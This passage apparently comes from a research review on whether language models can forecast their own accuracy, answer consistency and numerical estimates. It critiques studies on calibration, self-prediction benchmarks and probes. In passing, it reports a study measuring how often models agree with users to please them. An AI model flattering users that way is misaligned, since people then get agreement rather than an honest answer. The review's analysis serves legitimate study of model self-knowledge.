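| 25% for each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% for one wrong option, 1% for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If a model's confidence follows accuracy, it should be high in the first row and close to zero in the last, but if it follows consistency, it should be equally high in both. In the second case, a graph of confidence against accuracy would be U-shaped, with high confidence for questions the model nearly always gets right and for those where it nearly always gives the same wrong answer.

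Yax and colleagues found this U-shape on the academic and medical questions. On the medical test, the confidence of one of Alibaba's Qwen models correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The pattern reversed on the arithmetic test, where its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

One possible reason was that the arithmetic test was closer to its training data. The held-out questions asked models to multiply by a one-digit number, while the training questions included addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer ones. To check, the researchers tested every trained model on all the question sets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the models. A positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than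 consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All sets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic had learned how well they did at arithmetic, not a general ability to recognise their errors. On other subjects, their confidence followed consistency. Similarly, the further an individual test question was in meaning from the closest training questions, the more the confidence tended to match consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

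The two abilities also developed at different times. On the academic and medical questions, confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later it also followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics.

The probe could have been just reading the answer probabilities, since the model computes these from the same final activations. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Predictions were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, that difference largely disappeared. Information about how consistent an answer will be is therefore available well before the model finishes computing the answer.

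### Why repeated errors are hard to detect

A model trained to predict its accuracy might predict its consistency instead, because the two can have the same expected value. Suppose a model's answer shares are calibrated, so that an option it chooses 70% of the time is correct 70% of the time. Suppose also that the model has access to these shares but not to the correct answer. Each option's chance of being correct equals its share, so the model's expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares. For the earlier example of shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that sum is 0.54, which is also the probability that two of the model's answers agree. The model's best prediction of its accuracy is therefore its consistency.

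The sum can't be lower than one divided by the number of options, so such a model would never predict less than 25% on a question with four options. The Qwen model never went below 25% on the medical test, although its real accuracy on many questions was far lower because it kept choosing the same wrong answer. The calculation is idealised, since real models' answer shares are only roughly calibrated, but it suggests that the training didn't go wrong and that the models made about the best forecast they could without outside information on which answers were correct.

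If a model has learned a false claim from its training text as firmly as true ones, it will repeat the error consistently, and a confidence score of this kind will be high. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model. The models did learn to recognise some of them, but only on questions similar to those for which the researchers had supplied the correct answers. A hospital that wants warnings about a model's confident mistakes in cardiology would therefore probably need to train the model on cardiology questions with known answers.

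The result is more encouraging for someone who only wants to know whether an answer will change, because consistency was the part of the forecast that carried over to new subjects. But the models were small, the questions were multiple-choice, and the forecast came from a probe after tens of thousands of training steps. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can give the same information in words when a user asks.

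### How often are consistent models wrong?

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often models make consistent errors when they work as agents, taking several steps and using tools. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

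Mehta called a model consistent on a question if it took at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, and inconsistent if it took four or more. Consistent models were right 82% to 87% of the time, and inconsistent ones 41% to 65%. That still leaves a good many consistent errors. The last column of this table follows from Mehta's figures for the most common answer in ten runs:

| Model | Consistent and right, share of questions | Consistent and wrong, share of questions | Share of the model's errors that were consistent |
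|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 5.5% | 25% |

Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, and most of its errors were consistent. As models become more consistent, consistency may therefore become less useful for finding their remaining errors.

The true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the table shows. Mehta checked the consistent errors on the hardest questions and found that about 30% were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Question difficulty explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

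In one test, models answered only when three runs agreed. Accuracy rose to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The fourth, Gemini, barely improved. A good forecast of consistency could provide some of this benefit with one run instead of three, but like the three-run test, it would let consistent errors through.

Mehta also asked three of the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55 at detecting wrong answers, while consistency across five runs scored 0.65 to 0.74. Combining the two did not improve on consistency alone.

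In a smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They put 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 at predicting correctness, while agreement with three additional answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because the two models made only nine and eight errors. The tasks also differ, since a trivia answer depends mostly on whether the model knows a fact, while an agent can go wrong at any step. Both studies show the danger of repeated errors. In six of the 17 cases where these models were wrong, all three additional answers supported the error.

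### What each view can claim

Questions on which models are uncertain give the third view some support. In the number sequences, models gave substantial weight to answers they didn't choose, and in the Second Chance game the answers that changed tended to be the uncertain ones. It is misleading to speak of "the model's answer" to such questions. But the view doesn't extend to the distribution of answers. Yax and colleagues could predict how concentrated a model's answers would be on subjects outside its training, so the distribution had some stable properties.

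Models' statements about themselves fit the view that they judge their own answers as an outsider would. How much they hedge has little to do with how consistently they answer, their stated confidence relies on visible clues, and they describe the range of their answers well only after reading a sample of them. Yax and colleagues also liken models' knowledge of their own accuracy to that of an external observer, who can learn from examples which topics a model is good at.

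The best evidence for the inside view comes from models' decisions and activations. In the Delegate game, models acted on their uncertainty even after controls for visible difficulty. Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as "first-person" knowledge because it comes from the model's own internal state. Their experiment doesn't fully support that description, because a question that one model answers inconsistently may well get inconsistent answers from another. A different model might therefore have predicted the same consistency from the question alone.

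The researchers could test this without collecting new answers, because all ten of their models had already answered the same questions. They would need to train model A to predict model B's accuracy, then compare A's forecasts of B's consistency on unfamiliar subjects with B's forecasts of its own, and repeat this for other pairs. If the forecasts were equally accurate, the signal would come from knowledge about the questions, as the outsider view holds. If each model was clearly better at forecasting its own consistency, the own-model advantage that Binder and colleagues found for single answers would extend to how much those answers vary.

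## Can models forecast the numbers they will give in a fresh session?

When an answer is a number, forecasting how far it will move is more useful than forecasting only whether it will change. A model that puts the chance of an election upset at 30% in one session and 31% in the next has changed its answer, but hardly anyone would care. Once someone has seen a first answer, it is also useful to forecast whether the next will be higher or lower.

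### What a good forecast looks like

Suppose a model answers one question in many fresh sessions, and its answers scatter around an average m with a standard deviation s. If the scatter is bell-shaped (a normal distribution), the difference between two answers is bell-shaped too, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × s. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So:

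average gap between two sessions = √2 × √(2/π) × s ≈ 1.13s

Before the first session, the expected shift from the first answer to the second is zero, because a rise is as likely as a fall. After a first answer x, the expected shift is m − x, where m is the model's mean answer across fresh sessions.

If m = 30 and s = 8, two sessions differ by about 9 points on average. When the first answer is 42, the expected shift is −12, and the second answer will be lower about 93% of the time.

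After an unusual first answer, a model's answer in a fresh session tends to be closer to its average, an effect called regression to the mean. Repeating the first answer is therefore a poor forecast. Suppose a model's answers to a question have mean m = 30 and standard deviation s = 8. After a first answer of 42, a forecast of 42 has an expected squared error of 8² + 12² = 208, while a forecast of 30 has one of 64. Averaged over all possible first answers, repeating the first answer has an expected squared error of 2s², exactly twice that of forecasting m.

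The best forecast depends on how it is scored. If a model writes 30 in four sessions out of five and 60 in the fifth, its average is 36. A forecast of 36 has the lowest expected squared error, but a forecast of 30 is usually exactly right and misses by fewer points on average. A fair test therefore has to include the scoring rule in the model's instructions.

An outsider can also allow for regression to the mean, but only towards the average for questions in general. Suppose the model's averages on a large set of questions are themselves bell-shaped around 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who knows this and sees the first answer of 42, but doesn't know the model's average for this question, should forecast

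50 + (42 − 50) × 20² / (20² + 8²) ≈ 43

This forecast is for a slight rise, whereas a forecast based on the model's own average for the question would be for a fall to 30. Questions where the two forecasts differ this much would be a good test of whether models use information about their own answers.

### Predicting a verdict before reasoning about it

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of self-prediction tests. In one test, a model predicts the probabilities it will give after reasoning about an ethical dilemma.

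The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, A and B. A dilemma might involve an irreversible choice between being honest and sparing a close relative pain. They kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most about what to do.

Each model reasoned through a dilemma step by step and then gave its probabilities of choosing A and B. The researchers averaged these over ten runs. In separate queries, they told the model that it was about to reason through the dilemma and asked it to predict, without reasoning, the probabilities its "future self" would give. They averaged ten of these predictions as well. For comparison, they asked the model for its own probabilities with no reasoning and no mention of a future self.

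They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the average reasoned answer and q is the forecast, then for two options

KL(p‖q) = p(A) × ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) × ln[p(B)/q(B)]

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the forecast matches the reasoned answer exactly, and it grows quickly when the forecast gives a low probability to an action that has a substantial probability in the reasoned answer.

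On average, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 diverged much less from its reasoned answers than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues conclude that this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

### Could hedging explain the result?

I don't think the result shows that, because a forecast can also get closer to the reasoned answer just by being less extreme. This table gives the divergence in nats for three forecasts that a model could make without knowing anything about its later answer:

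| Average reasoned answer (A/B) | Forecast 50/50 | Forecast 75/25 | Forecast 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the reasoned answers average 60/40, an immediate answer of 95/5 has a divergence of 0.56 from that average, while an answer of 50/50 has a divergence of 0.02. A prompt that merely made the model noncommittal would therefore remove over 95% of the divergence. The prediction prompt could easily have this effect, since its mention of detailed reasoning suggests that the dilemma is difficult.

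Naphade and colleagues don't report how a constant 50/50 forecast would have scored, so their result could reflect either self-prediction or hedging. They chose dilemmas on which different models disagreed, but GPT-5.2 could still have reached a firm conclusion on most of them. If its reasoned answers were usually near 90/10, a 50/50 forecast would have scored badly and hedging would be a weaker explanation. The researchers could check this with the probabilities they have already collected.

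Beating a constant 50/50 forecast wouldn't be quite enough either. Suppose the reasoned answers are 60/40 on half of the dilemmas and 90/10 on the other half. Forecasting 75/25 every time gives an average divergence of 0.06, against 0.19 for a constant 50/50 and 0.29 for a constant 95/5, even though it doesn't distinguish the two groups. A better test would also check whether the model's predictions beat forecasts made by moving every immediate answer towards 50/50 by the same proportion.

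Averaging over ten runs can also make erratic predictions look like sensible hedges. If a model predicts 90/10 in five runs and 10/90 in the other five, its average prediction is 50/50, which has a divergence of only 0.02 from a reasoned answer of 60/40. The individual predictions have an average divergence of 0.53. A user who asks once would get one of these individual predictions, so the researchers should score them too.

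The researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3 32B, one of Alibaba's open models. With the prediction prompt, the model's attention (the weights that control how much each earlier token influences the current one) was spread more evenly over the text than when it answered immediately. Copying this attention pattern, at one layer, into a run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its preference between A and B. The researchers suggest that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. A broader analysis might well bring a quick answer closer to a reasoned one, but the prompt would then have improved the quick answer without the model having information about what it would later conclude.

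### Comparing self-predictions with other models' predictions

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is some evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, and they showed it without the extra training that Binder and colleagues used.

But the p-value covers four tasks together, and only the dilemma task involved forecasting a number. In the other three, a model predicted a particular word of its answer, identified which prompt had produced a text, or guessed a secret word from its own clues. GPT-5.2 wasn't among the models in this comparison. The researchers also didn't control for similarity between models, and that similarity accounted for the whole apparent advantage in Song and colleagues' grammar study.

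The choice of dilemmas may have increased the advantage. The researchers kept only dilemmas that divided three judge models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, also took part in the comparison. A model that predicts another by imagining its own reaction will do worst where the two disagree. These dilemmas are therefore useful for detecting differences between models, but the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

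The results include an unexplained row labelled "Self Introspection". If it shows the average score of models predicting their own answers, that average was 68.7% on the dilemma task. This is about six points above the average of the ten named models, but slightly below the 70.3% of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In that case, a user might get a better forecast from the best available model than from the model whose answer is being predicted.

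### Direct tests are scarce

Few researchers seem to have asked a model directly what number it will give in a fresh session. Even fewer seem to have shown a model one of its earlier estimates and asked it to forecast how its next estimate will differ.

The closest test is the Confidence-Recall task in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, which also includes other numerical self-predictions. A model answers a question and states its confidence between 0 and 1. In a separate query, it has to give the confidence it reported earlier, without solving the problem again. The prompt uses the word "recall", but the model has no record of the first query, so it has to predict the number.

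The table shows skill scores for three open models, measured against a rule that always gives the model's average confidence:

| Model | No extra training | Trained on this task | Trained on all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.261 | −0.157 | −0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.081 | −0.058 | −0.056 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.222 | −0.085 | −0.034 |

Every score is negative, even after training, so the models did worse than the rule.

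Still, these scores probably understate how well the models predict themselves. Zeng and colleagues gave every unreadable reply the largest possible error, so a model whose readable predictions were all perfect could score about −0.26 if 26% of its replies were unreadable. Some of the unreadable replies may have been reasonable objections that the model couldn't recall an earlier conversation. Across the whole benchmark, better formatting accounted for more than half of the gains from training for Llama and GPT-OSS, but only 12% for Qwen. Qwen's negative scores are therefore more likely to reflect poor predictions.

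The models may also have stated nearly the same confidence for every question, which would have left very little to predict. Estimates of uncertain future events would be a better test because they vary more between questions and between sessions.

*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models can predict how often they will behave in a certain way, such as agreeing with users to please them. Even when models were given the exact test questions, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged only 0.24. Using other models' average behaviour as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.53. The paper measured rates of behaviour rather than numbers that a model writes, but the result suggests comparing any self-forecast with the average answer of other models.

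### Information a model has but may not report

A model could fail these tests even if its activations contained the right information. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) studied models that continue a series of numbers. It sampled 100 continuations of each series and trained probes to predict their centre and spread from the model's activations. The probes recovered both without the model having to write out any numbers.

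So the activations contain information about roughly what number will come next and how much it will vary, at least when a model is continuing a series. But the researchers trained the probes on the model's sampled numbers, and they didn't show that the model could report the same information if asked. Another model's activations might predict those numbers just as well.

A stated plan can also differ greatly from what a model does. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, did so in only 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models they tested nearly always chose whichever answer was supposed to be more common, and raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

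The same thing happened when the models worked out the probabilities themselves. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material could belong to either of two genes. The evidence so far included 1,000 fragments from gene A and 1,500 from gene B, and the aim was to keep the final totals close to the true proportions. Five models correctly concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, but almost never did.

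Yang and Zhang didn't ask the models to predict their own answers, but a model that used its stated plan as a forecast would be badly wrong. A 45/55 mix implies that two answers agree about half the time. Gemini's actual split was 2/98, which implies that they agree 96% of the time, so its answers were far more stable than the plan implied.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give ranges that they were 99% sure contained the true values. The ranges did so only 65% of the time, but they could still have been good forecasts of the models' next estimates. In the example with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 8, about 99% of the model's answers fall between 9 and 51. That range is an excellent forecast of the model's next answer even if the true value is 60.

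Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they ignore the less likely answers in their own distribution. If so, models might also underestimate how far their numbers will move in a fresh session, but that needs a separate test. The researchers used errors on other questions to decide how much to widen the models' ranges, which raised coverage to 99% without improving the models' self-knowledge. Someone could do the same for repeated estimates by recording how far a model's numbers moved on earlier questions.

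### Simple rules that a self-forecast must beat

A self-forecast of a number is useful only if it does better than rules that require no self-knowledge. One is to repeat the last answer. Another, if several earlier answers to the same question are available, is to use their average. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the expected errors are:

| Forecast of the next answer | Expected squared error | Square root, in points |
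|---|---|---|
| Repeat one earlier answer | 128 | 11.3 |
| Average five earlier answers | 77 | 8.8 |
| Know the true average | 64 | 8.0 |

Given these figures, if a model's estimate of its own average is typically off by e points, its forecast of the next answer has an expected squared error of 64 + e². This is more accurate than asking the question once and assuming the same number again if e is below 8, and more accurate than averaging five answers if e is below about 3.6.

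If there is only one earlier answer, researchers should also test a forecast that moves it towards the model's average across many questions, as in the calculation that turned 42 into 43. A self-forecast that is more accurate than repeating the earlier answer, but not more accurate than this adjustment, may reflect only the general tendency for unusual answers to be followed by more ordinary ones.

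The baseline a model should beat when forecasting how far its answers will move comes from Zhu and Griffiths, who found that probabilities near 50% move most. In a simple version, the average gap is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's average answer. If the gap is 10 points at 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

The test is also useful only if the numbers vary enough between sessions to be worth forecasting. In Harshavardhan's small experiment, stated confidence varied so little that the average gap between fresh sessions would be only about 1.2 to 1.6 points, assuming a normal distribution. With gaps this small, rounding to the nearest whole number affects the result almost as much as the forecast does.
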